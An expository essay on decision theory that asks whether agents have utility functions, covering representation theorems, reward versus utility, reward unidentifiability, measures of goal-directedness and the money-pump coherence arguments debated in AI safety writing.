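# Do agents have utility functions? Critiques of utility-based accounts of agency and preference

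## What does it mean to say that an agent has a utility function?

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. An option's expected number is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An agent whose choices fit this description is called an expected utility maximiser. An agent is anything that chooses between options. Most of the theory concerns people, but researchers have also fitted it to the choices of rats and pigeons, and computer scientists use it to describe programs.

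The idea of a utility function began with gambling. Seventeenth-century mathematicians thought a gambler should maximise expected money. Nicolas Bernoulli then found a game that posed a problem for this rule. The bank tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet most people would pay only a small sum to play, as Thoma notes in *Decision Theory*. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli answered that gamblers should maximise expected utility instead, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty.

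Bernoulli started from utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead from an agent's preferences between gambles. They proved that if those preferences obey four conditions, a utility function exists that fits them. Economists often treat the two versions as one theory. Moscati (2023) rightly distinguishes them in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, since much of the confusion over whether agents "have" utility functions comes from conflating the two.

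### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the agent. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. Getting coffee for certain is also a lottery, with probability 1 on coffee.

A preference relation is the agent's ranking of these options in pairs. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

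If an agent consistently ranks finitely many options, we can represent the ranking by giving higher-ranked options higher numbers. Any numbers in the right order will do, so their averages mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and the other between options numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison. To assign numbers whose averages mean something, we need to know how the agent ranks the gambles themselves.

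Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are conditions on that larger ranking. Below, A, B and C are any lotteries, and pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

- **Completeness:** A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two options. Having no view is different from being indifferent. Thoma imagines someone who has lived in Germany all her life and simply has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming. She violates the axiom.
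- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This excludes cycles, such as preferring onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse option exactly matches the one in between.
- **Independence:** for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

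Continuity implies that, for some small enough chance of death, the agent would accept that chance in return for ten dollars. Many people say they would never take such a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross the street, which carries a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

### The theorem, and a worked example

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

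L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x, and each sum runs over all the outcomes.

Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. These preferences determine only the order of the three utilities. Suppose the agent also finds tea for certain as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. If we set u(coffee) = 1 and u(water) = 0, then u(tea) must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

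That one answer determines every other choice among lotteries over the three drinks. An even gamble between coffee and water has expected utility 0.5, which is less than tea's 0.7, so the agent takes the tea. A coin toss between tea and water has expected utility 0.35, and a 40% chance of coffee (otherwise water) has 0.4, so the agent takes the chance of coffee.

The proof generalises the same trick, using a best outcome and a worst one. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some lottery between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. Multiplying the probabilities through then reduces any lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent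 prefers lotteries in which it is higher. An outcome's utility is therefore the probability at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and the best-or-worst lottery, and the proof assumes nothing about pleasure or strength of feeling.

The choice of 1 for coffee and 0 for water was arbitrary. The table shows what happens under two other scales.

| Option | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
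| Coffee | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Tea | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Even gamble, coffee or water | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 70% coffee, 30% water | 0.7 | 12 | 0.7 |

Under 10u + 5, the agent still prefers tea to the even gamble, 12 against 10, and is still indifferent between tea and the 70% lottery. The same holds for any au + b with a above 0. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of au + b is a times the old expected utility plus b, so the order of the options stays the same. Squaring the original utilities keeps coffee above tea and tea above water, but it puts the even gamble above tea, which contradicts this agent's preferences. This is why utility is usually said to be unique up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

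Ratios of utilities therefore have no meaning in this theory. Coffee is three times as good as water on the 10u + 5 scale, but the ratio is undefined on the original scale. Ratios of differences are meaningful, and the step from tea to coffee is three sevenths of the step from water to tea on both scales. We also can't use the numbers to compare people. Two agents could give identical answers to every question about drinks even if one finds coffee a delight and the other finds it the least bad option.

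The axioms also exclude some preferences that real people have. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices like these:

- 2,400 dollars for certain, or a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars, or a 33% chance of 2,500, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the sure 2,400 in the first pair and the chance of 2,500 in the second, but no utility function fits both choices. Both options in the first pair include a 66% chance of 2,400. Once that is cancelled, the first choice requires 0.34·u(2,400) to exceed 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0). Both options in the second pair include a 66% chance of nothing, and once that is cancelled, the second choice requires the reverse. The two pairs differ only in what the shared 66% pays, and independence is the condition that this difference should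 not affect the choice.

### Savage's addition

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in a casino, but in most choices they aren't. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, assigns a comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable one to rain. Preferences between acts can reveal beliefs, since someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts obey his axioms, which include a close relative of independence, then there is exactly one probability function P over states, and a utility function u unique up to scale and zero point, such that the agent prefers the act f with the higher Σ P(s)·u(f(s)). Probabilities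 and utilities are thus both derived from preferences. But the agent must rank every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody could perform. Thoma's example is an act that brings her great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

### As-if, mentalist and normative claims

"This agent has a utility function" can mean at least three things, and people often pass from one to another without noticing.

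The most modest reading, the as-if reading, is that a utility function summarises the agent's choices without describing what goes on inside the agent. Moscati quotes the classic statement, from a 1948 article by Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", whether or not they actually do. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. He accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and rejects every option that costs more than 600,000, and no option falls in between. His decisions are consistent with a price of 510,000 dollars per life, and equally with 590,000, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never thinks of one.

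Mentalists make the stronger claim that utilities stand for real states of the agent, such as the strength of its desires. According to Moscati, if Bernoulli's theory is read as psychology, the decision maker works out the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the agent ranks the lotteries and picks the top one. The theorist derives the utility function afterwards, and it plays no part in the decision.

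The theorem does not close the gap between these two claims. It shows that an expected utility description fits certain preferences, but not that it is the only description that fits them, and Thoma observes that it is unclear why this description, rather than another, should capture the agent's actual beliefs and desires. A program that looks up its answers in a fixed table could satisfy all four axioms over the drinks in the example without containing anything that resembles a 0.7 for tea. Conversely, a gambler might have definite strengths of desire but be so bad at arithmetic that his choices fit no utility function. A mentalist would say that he has utilities and fails to maximise them, whereas on the as-if reading he has no utilities to maximise.

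Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically favour the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one. Economists can favour the behaviourist reading without holding that minds are off limits to science. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from duty and after long thought. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that a theory that doesn't specify the mechanism behind choices can cover all of these cases, as well as the pigeons.

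The dispute is also about what a preference is. If "prefers A to B" just means "would choose A over B", then completeness is almost guaranteed, because an agent facing two options has to end up with one of them. But if a preference is a judgement that A is better, an agent can lack one, and completeness becomes a substantial requirement.

Some also make the normative claim that a rational agent ought to have a utility function and maximise it. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this bluntly: an agent must do so "on pain of stupidity". The usual argument is that agents who violate the axioms can fall into money pumps, series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with less than it could have kept. What the norm requires depends on how one interprets utility. If utilities are real strengths of desire, the agent should choose whatever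 best serves its desires on average. If utilities only summarise preferences, an agent that obeys the axioms already maximises expected utility by acting on its preferences, and an agent that violates them has no utility function to maximise. People who hold this as-if reading therefore usually turn the norm into advice to have preferences that obey the axioms. On either reading, the norm requires only consistency, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should like coffee or care about anybody else.

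The normative claim could be true while the descriptive one is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats Savage's theory as the canonical account of choice and then reviews its best-known empirical shortcomings. But people who choose as Allais described may be making a mistake. The norm also doesn't require anyone to calculate expected utilities. Thoma separates a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them, and an agent who is bad at estimating expected utilities may meet the standard more often by following a simple rule of thumb. Okasha thinks the choice between the mentalist and as-if readings should depend on the purpose. He favors the mentalist reading for describing people and considers the as-if reading at least indispensable for telling them what is rational.

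### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its terms sound like those of utility theory but differ from them in ways that matter later in this report.

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it can face. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function π that gives, for each state s and each available action a, the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes a in s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lets the rule depend on the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. A policy fully describes the agent's behaviour without assigning numbers to how good anything is.

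A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. In a standard example from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot collects empty cans. At each step it can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to base and recharge, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. The return is the total of these rewards over time. In the simplest case it is a plain sum, but researchers more often discount later rewards, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can change which outcome counts as better. Three cans now are worth 3, while four cans two steps later are worth 3.24 if γ is 0.9 but only 2.56 if γ is 0.8.

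Reward comes from outside the agent. A designer writes the reward function, possibly before the robot has moved, and the robot then receives the numbers step by step. For utility, a theorist instead starts with an agent's preferences and works out numbers that summarise them. On its first day, the can-collecting robot may wander at random. It already has a reward function, but its behaviour shows no preference for cans. Conversely, a person choosing between tea and coffee has preferences, but nobody is giving them scores.

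A return can also be a utility function. Levine defines utility over whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of states, observations and actions, and a return is also a number for a complete run. If an agent prefers whichever policy has the higher expected return, then the return is a utility function for that agent. (The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can take this form.) But this depends on the agent's preferences, which writing down a reward function does not create.

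Another difference is that adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy has the highest return, whereas adding 5 to every outcome's utility doesn't change the preferences it represents, as the drinks example showed. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 for each step until it finds the exit. The policy that leaves fastest has the highest return. If we add 2 to each reward, so that every step earns +1, the policy that stays in the maze as long as possible has the highest return.

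## Does all behaviour maximise some utility function?

In one sense, all behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that fixes a single action for each situation, and let the outcomes be complete histories of what the agent observes and does. Let U(h) = 1 if the agent follows the policy at every step of history h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 whatever its environment does, and no policy can get more than 1, so the policy maximises expected utility.

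Suppose a robot presses a left or a right button at each of three steps, so there are eight possible histories. If it presses left, right, right, we can define a utility function U that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, and the robot has maximised U. A rock also maximises a utility function defined this way, since its policy is to do nothing in every situation.

U has to be all-or-nothing. If it gave a point for each step on which the agent followed the policy, some agents could score higher by disobeying. If the policy were "leave the game at step three, and play on at every other step", an agent that stayed at step three would lose one point but then get another at every later step by playing on.

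Cyclic preferences between pizzas fit no utility function over pizzas, but the same behaviour can maximise a utility function over complete histories. Someone who swaps onions for mushrooms, mushrooms for pineapple and pineapple for onions ends up with the pizza she started with. Her choices conflict if the outcomes are pizzas, because the same pizza appears in more than one choice. They don't conflict if the outcomes are complete histories, because each history occurs only once. "Onions after three swaps" and "onions after no swaps" are different histories, so a utility function can rank the first above the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits this because it leaves open what counts as an outcome.

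### Shah's use of the construction

Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, meaning that their choices fit expected utility theory. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't imply that a very capable AI system must pursue goals. According to the LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Shah reasoned that all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

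Shah gives the example of a robot that just twitches. It isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, whereas a robot with that aim would have a reason to protect its power supply. If the twitching robot breaks down at noon, it has still maximised a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching until noon and then breaking down, and 0 to anything else.

The argument is sound, and it is accepted even in the LessWrong post that criticises Shah for missing something important. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct, though he thought the issue more complex than Shah had made it. Shah's conclusion is also fairly narrow. He wanted people who worry about AI to start from the premise that AI systems will pursue goals, and to argue for it directly instead of deriving it from utility theory.

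### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The construction finds one function for each policy, but many others fit equally well. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero at every step, a result that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed in 2000 and that Abel, Barreto and colleagues cite in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). Every policy then has a return of zero, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect if the agent, unlike the robot in the maze, can't change the number of steps.

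Ng and Russell were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One way to exclude the zero function is to choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Observing the agent in many environments also narrows the candidates. But people are often bad at getting what they want, and both methods work less well for such agents.

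A common fix is to assume that people sometimes make mistakes, but make worse mistakes less often. This fails when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, because a program using this assumption will infer that she wants the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any π and any R, the planner that ignores R and always outputs π makes the pair fit.

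Suppose a man buys a coffee every morning. Here are three of the pairs that fit his policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for others | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for others | He wants to avoid exactly what he does, and always fails |

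Any sensible account of what a person wants also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. One account of a man who buys coffee is that he likes it and is reasonably good at getting it. The opposite account, that he hates coffee and is just as reliably bad at avoiding it, predicts the same purchases.

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the man will do. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Any pair that fits has to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π, and the three pairs in the table add only a few lines of code to π. The mirror image is only slightly more complex than the original, since it adds just two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because simplicity depends on the programming language, and a contrived language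 could make any chosen pair the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, and an observer who could look inside the agent would have more evidence. In a chess program, for instance, she might find one piece of code that scores positions and another that searches for moves leading to high scores.

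### Restricting utility to outcomes

Defenders of utility descriptions often object that the trivial function assigns value to the agent's own actions, when it should assign value only to results. The AI Alignment Forum post *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting that meets this requirement. Each action leads to one definite next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value.

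This restriction does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garden from both the hall and the shed. It goes to the kitchen from the hall and to the garden from the shed. If only the final room matters, the first choice requires u(kitchen) ≥ u(garden) and the second requires the reverse, so the robot can't value one room more than the other. A function that assigns both rooms the same utility still fits, but it would fit anything the robot did. A defender therefore has to rule out such constant functions as well.

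The restriction also excludes a lot of ordinary human motivation. Many people care whether they earned their money or stole it, and someone may take a walk for the sake of the walk. One could include the past in the description of the final state, for instance by including everyone's memories, but that would allow the trivial function again. The axioms also don't require an agent to value only final states, so the claim that an agent does so needs its own evidence.

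In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace defends the weaker claim that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. Shah's logical point doesn't refute this claim, but the claim relies on some utility functions being more plausible than others. If a function that rewards one exact pattern of twitches is as likely as one that rewards staying warm, we learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it maximises some function.

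### Requiring the function to be simple

The obvious way to pick out the more plausible utility functions is by simplicity. The trivial function contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing it takes about as long as describing the policy, or longer. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts just as well as one that models the world and works out which action maximises a strange utility function, and it is shorter. A strong chess program's play, by contrast, is hard to describe compactly without mentioning winning.

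I think this reply answers Shah's examples but not Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Suppose the shortest description of the chess program's policy is "search for winning moves". We can call winning the reward and searching the planner, or we can put the whole phrase into the planner and set the reward to zero, which adds almost no length. So we can use simplicity to show that a goal-based description compresses the behaviour, but not to identify which part of that description is the goal.

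The post also offers a looser definition, under which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops this way, but they shouldn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. A commenter answered that the definition was also meant to cover mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. That is a fair answer about danger, but whether a laptop counts as goal-directed still depends on who is predicting it.

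### Requiring predictions in new situations

Shah points out that "our best model of this agent is that it pursues a goal" can mean either that we know too little to do better, or that the model predicts accurately in situations we haven't yet seen. A utility description of the second kind is a substantial claim about the agent.

In the drinks example, we could predict the agent's other choices from its one answer about tea, and any of those predictions could have been wrong. The trivial function can't be wrong in this way, because nobody can write it down until they know what the agent does in the new situation. The LessWrong post compares using it to explaining an event by saying the lady down the street is a witch.

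New situations can also distinguish between goals that fit earlier behaviour equally well. If a robot's charger has always stood by the window, an observer can't tell whether the robot seeks the charger or the window until someone moves the charger. But predicting behaviour successfully supports only the as-if reading. As in the coffee drinker's case, an observer could predict every choice a man makes and still have his likes and dislikes reversed.

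### A measure of goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to turn goal-directedness into a number. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then picks a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward function) / P(π₀ | random policy).

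Suppose a robot is in either the kitchen or the garden, and at each step it can stay or switch. It has four policies: go to the kitchen and stay there, go to the garden and stay there, always stay where it is, or always switch. If we pick a policy at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If we instead draw a random reward for each place, one reward will almost certainly be higher, and the best policy is to go to that place and stay. The kitchen and garden policies are each best half the time, so they score ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, while the other two score 0. The zero reward function doesn't affect these scores, because a random draw almost never produces it.

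Listing the policies is impractical in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how a policy arose. If the two methods are equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives a probability q that the policy came from a reward function, then G = q/(1−q). A q of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. They calculated an optimal policy for half of them and used a random policy for the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy stayed put in a state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and could reach more states. Xu and Rivera also report preliminary results from applying a looser version of the test to a language model.

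This shows that a simple classifier can detect differences between optimal policies for random rewards and random policies, but not that the score matches what people mean by having a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no agreed standard to check the score against. Staying put is only a statistical clue, since the robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there has one of the highest scores in the two-room example.

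The score also depends on which reward functions can be drawn. If the robot is rewarded for moving between rooms instead of for being in them, some reward functions make switching for ever optimal, and that policy's score rises above 0 even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this one. They start from a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which they split into four conditions, and claim that each requires the observer to choose a reference point:

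- **An agent has a boundary.** A person using a stick might or might not include the stick. For a program that runs on a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers.
- **An agent is the source of its actions.** Whether it counts as the source depends on which variables the observer puts into her model of causes and effects.
- **An agent has a goal.** A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
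- **An agent adapts.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts if any change of output counts. If only a change in the policy itself counts, it doesn't.

They conclude that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame, meaning a set of these four choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

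Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that agency depends on a frame of reference, but less convincingly that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet once we choose the road as the frame, a car has a definite speed. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. If we treat a working thermostat as having the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, we can correctly predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window in winter. No goal we could give a rock lets us predict its path better than gravity and the slope do. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful.

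### What a utility description has to exclude

A utility description is informative about an agent only if some possible behaviour would falsify it. The observer therefore has to specify in advance what counts as an outcome, which utility functions are allowed, and how competent the agent is. If she leaves the outcomes open, she can redescribe any surprising choice as part of a history that the agent values. If she allows a function that assigns every outcome the same utility, every action maximises it. If she leaves the agent's competence open, she can explain any choice as a mistake.

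Suppose an observer claims that the can-collecting robot maximises the number of cans it collects by evening and is good at this. Her claim rules out the robot driving past a can it has seen when it has plenty of charge and nothing better to collect. If the robot does drive past, and she replies that it must have valued driving past that can, then her original claim ruled out nothing.

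## Does an agent without a utility function lose out?

Once we fix what counts as an outcome, some agents' choices fit no utility function. According to the coherence argument, these agents waste things they value, so the choices of sufficiently capable agents will fit one. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed the argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

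The argument uses the idea of dominance. One option dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The reasoning is then:

1. An agent that doesn't fit expected utility theory will, in at least some situations, choose a dominated option.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't choose dominated options.
3. So sufficiently capable agents fit expected utility theory.

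This is a prediction about what capable agents will do, so it needs different support from the normative claim that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 coin for the swap. It starts with A and 10 coins. It pays 1 coin to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A and 7 coins, when it could have kept all 10 by refusing every trade. Each further round costs it another 3 coins.

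Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to rates of exchange. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3. If she had kept to any single rate, she could not have lost fruit this way.

He also describes a money pump for people who choose as Allais described. Most people prefer 1 million dollars for certain to a 90% chance of 5 million. But if we halve both chances of winning, most prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. In the money pump, a switch has two settings, "certain million" and "90% gamble", and starts at "certain million". Someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, she has a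 50% chance of 1 million and would rather have a 45% chance of 5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, she would rather have the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

These pumps work on agents that consider only the current offer, so an agent that foresees later offers can often escape. Suppose the cyclic agent knows all three offers in advance, and knows that trading ends as soon as it refuses one. Once it holds B, it will pay for A, so swapping C for B would leave it with A and 7 coins. It prefers C and 9 coins, so it buys C and stops, having paid 1 coin for something it prefers to A. The player with the switch can likewise foresee that she will want to switch back, and keep her pennies by leaving the switch alone. But she then misses a gamble that she preferred before the toss.

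Defenders of the argument therefore need money pumps that work even on agents that know every offer in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, presents a set of them. But Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, notes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

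The philosopher Adam Bales points out a further weakness in the money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent gets a slightly lower risk for its penny, so this is not a guaranteed loss, even if it looks foolish.

### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" establish the argument's first premise. Thornley looked up the theorems they cite and concluded that none does.

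| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit an expected utility description | They don't mention dominated options |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
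| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It covers neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He can trade one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. He values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he accepts, and loses a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. This is a good reason to have beliefs that obey the rules of probability, but it doesn't show that he must be able to rank every pair of outcomes.

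The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise, and Yudkowsky thinks it is the real argument for expected utility. He acknowledges that his own examples are only informal arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from avoiding losses alone. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles must form a full ranking. Thoma's example of a lifelong German who has no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming shows that such preferences need not form a full ranking.

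Commenters objected to Thornley's title. They wanted the term "coherence theorem" to cover any proof that agents who follow certain principles must have a certain property, which would include von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One said Thornley's claim was like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because someone could reject the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that coherence theorems exist under the looser definition, but that they still don't establish the first premise. He is right that they don't, and the argument is the same whatever the theorems are called.

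Another objection was that hardly anyone believes every capable AI system must fit expected utility theory exactly. A system might violate an axiom only over something trivial that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that any agent violating the theory would choose a dominated option in at least one possible situation. He can refute that claim with just one kind of agent that violates an axiom but never has to choose a dominated option.

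### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley's example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has what he calls a preferential gap between two options when it finds neither at least as good as the other. He distinguishes a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, even if we add a dollar to the egg.

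Let A+ be the egg and the dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A+ to A, and has a gap between A+ and B and another between A and B. These gaps can't both be indifference, because transitivity would then make her indifferent between A+ and A.

The woman's preferences seem to expose her to a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. She has A+, and a trader offers her B for it. She has no preference for A+ over B, so she may accept. The trader then offers her A for B, and she may accept again, which would leave her a dollar worse off than when she started.

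But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After she trades A+ for the album, she refuses to trade the album for A, because A is worse than A+. She keeps the album, which she never ranked below the egg.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X and must then choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. It could make her act against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and she would have foreseen that giving up X could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept X. If she couldn't foresee the offers, we can blame any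 loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump meant to force a loss. It relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the woman holds the album, A+ is no longer available, so by this principle swapping the album for A can't be irrational. Yet making both swaps is irrational, because she loses a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, so the irrational choice must be giving up A+ for the album. He infers that a rational agent has to keep A+ whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A. He then uses this requirement to build a pump that agents with gaps can't escape without violating the requirement.

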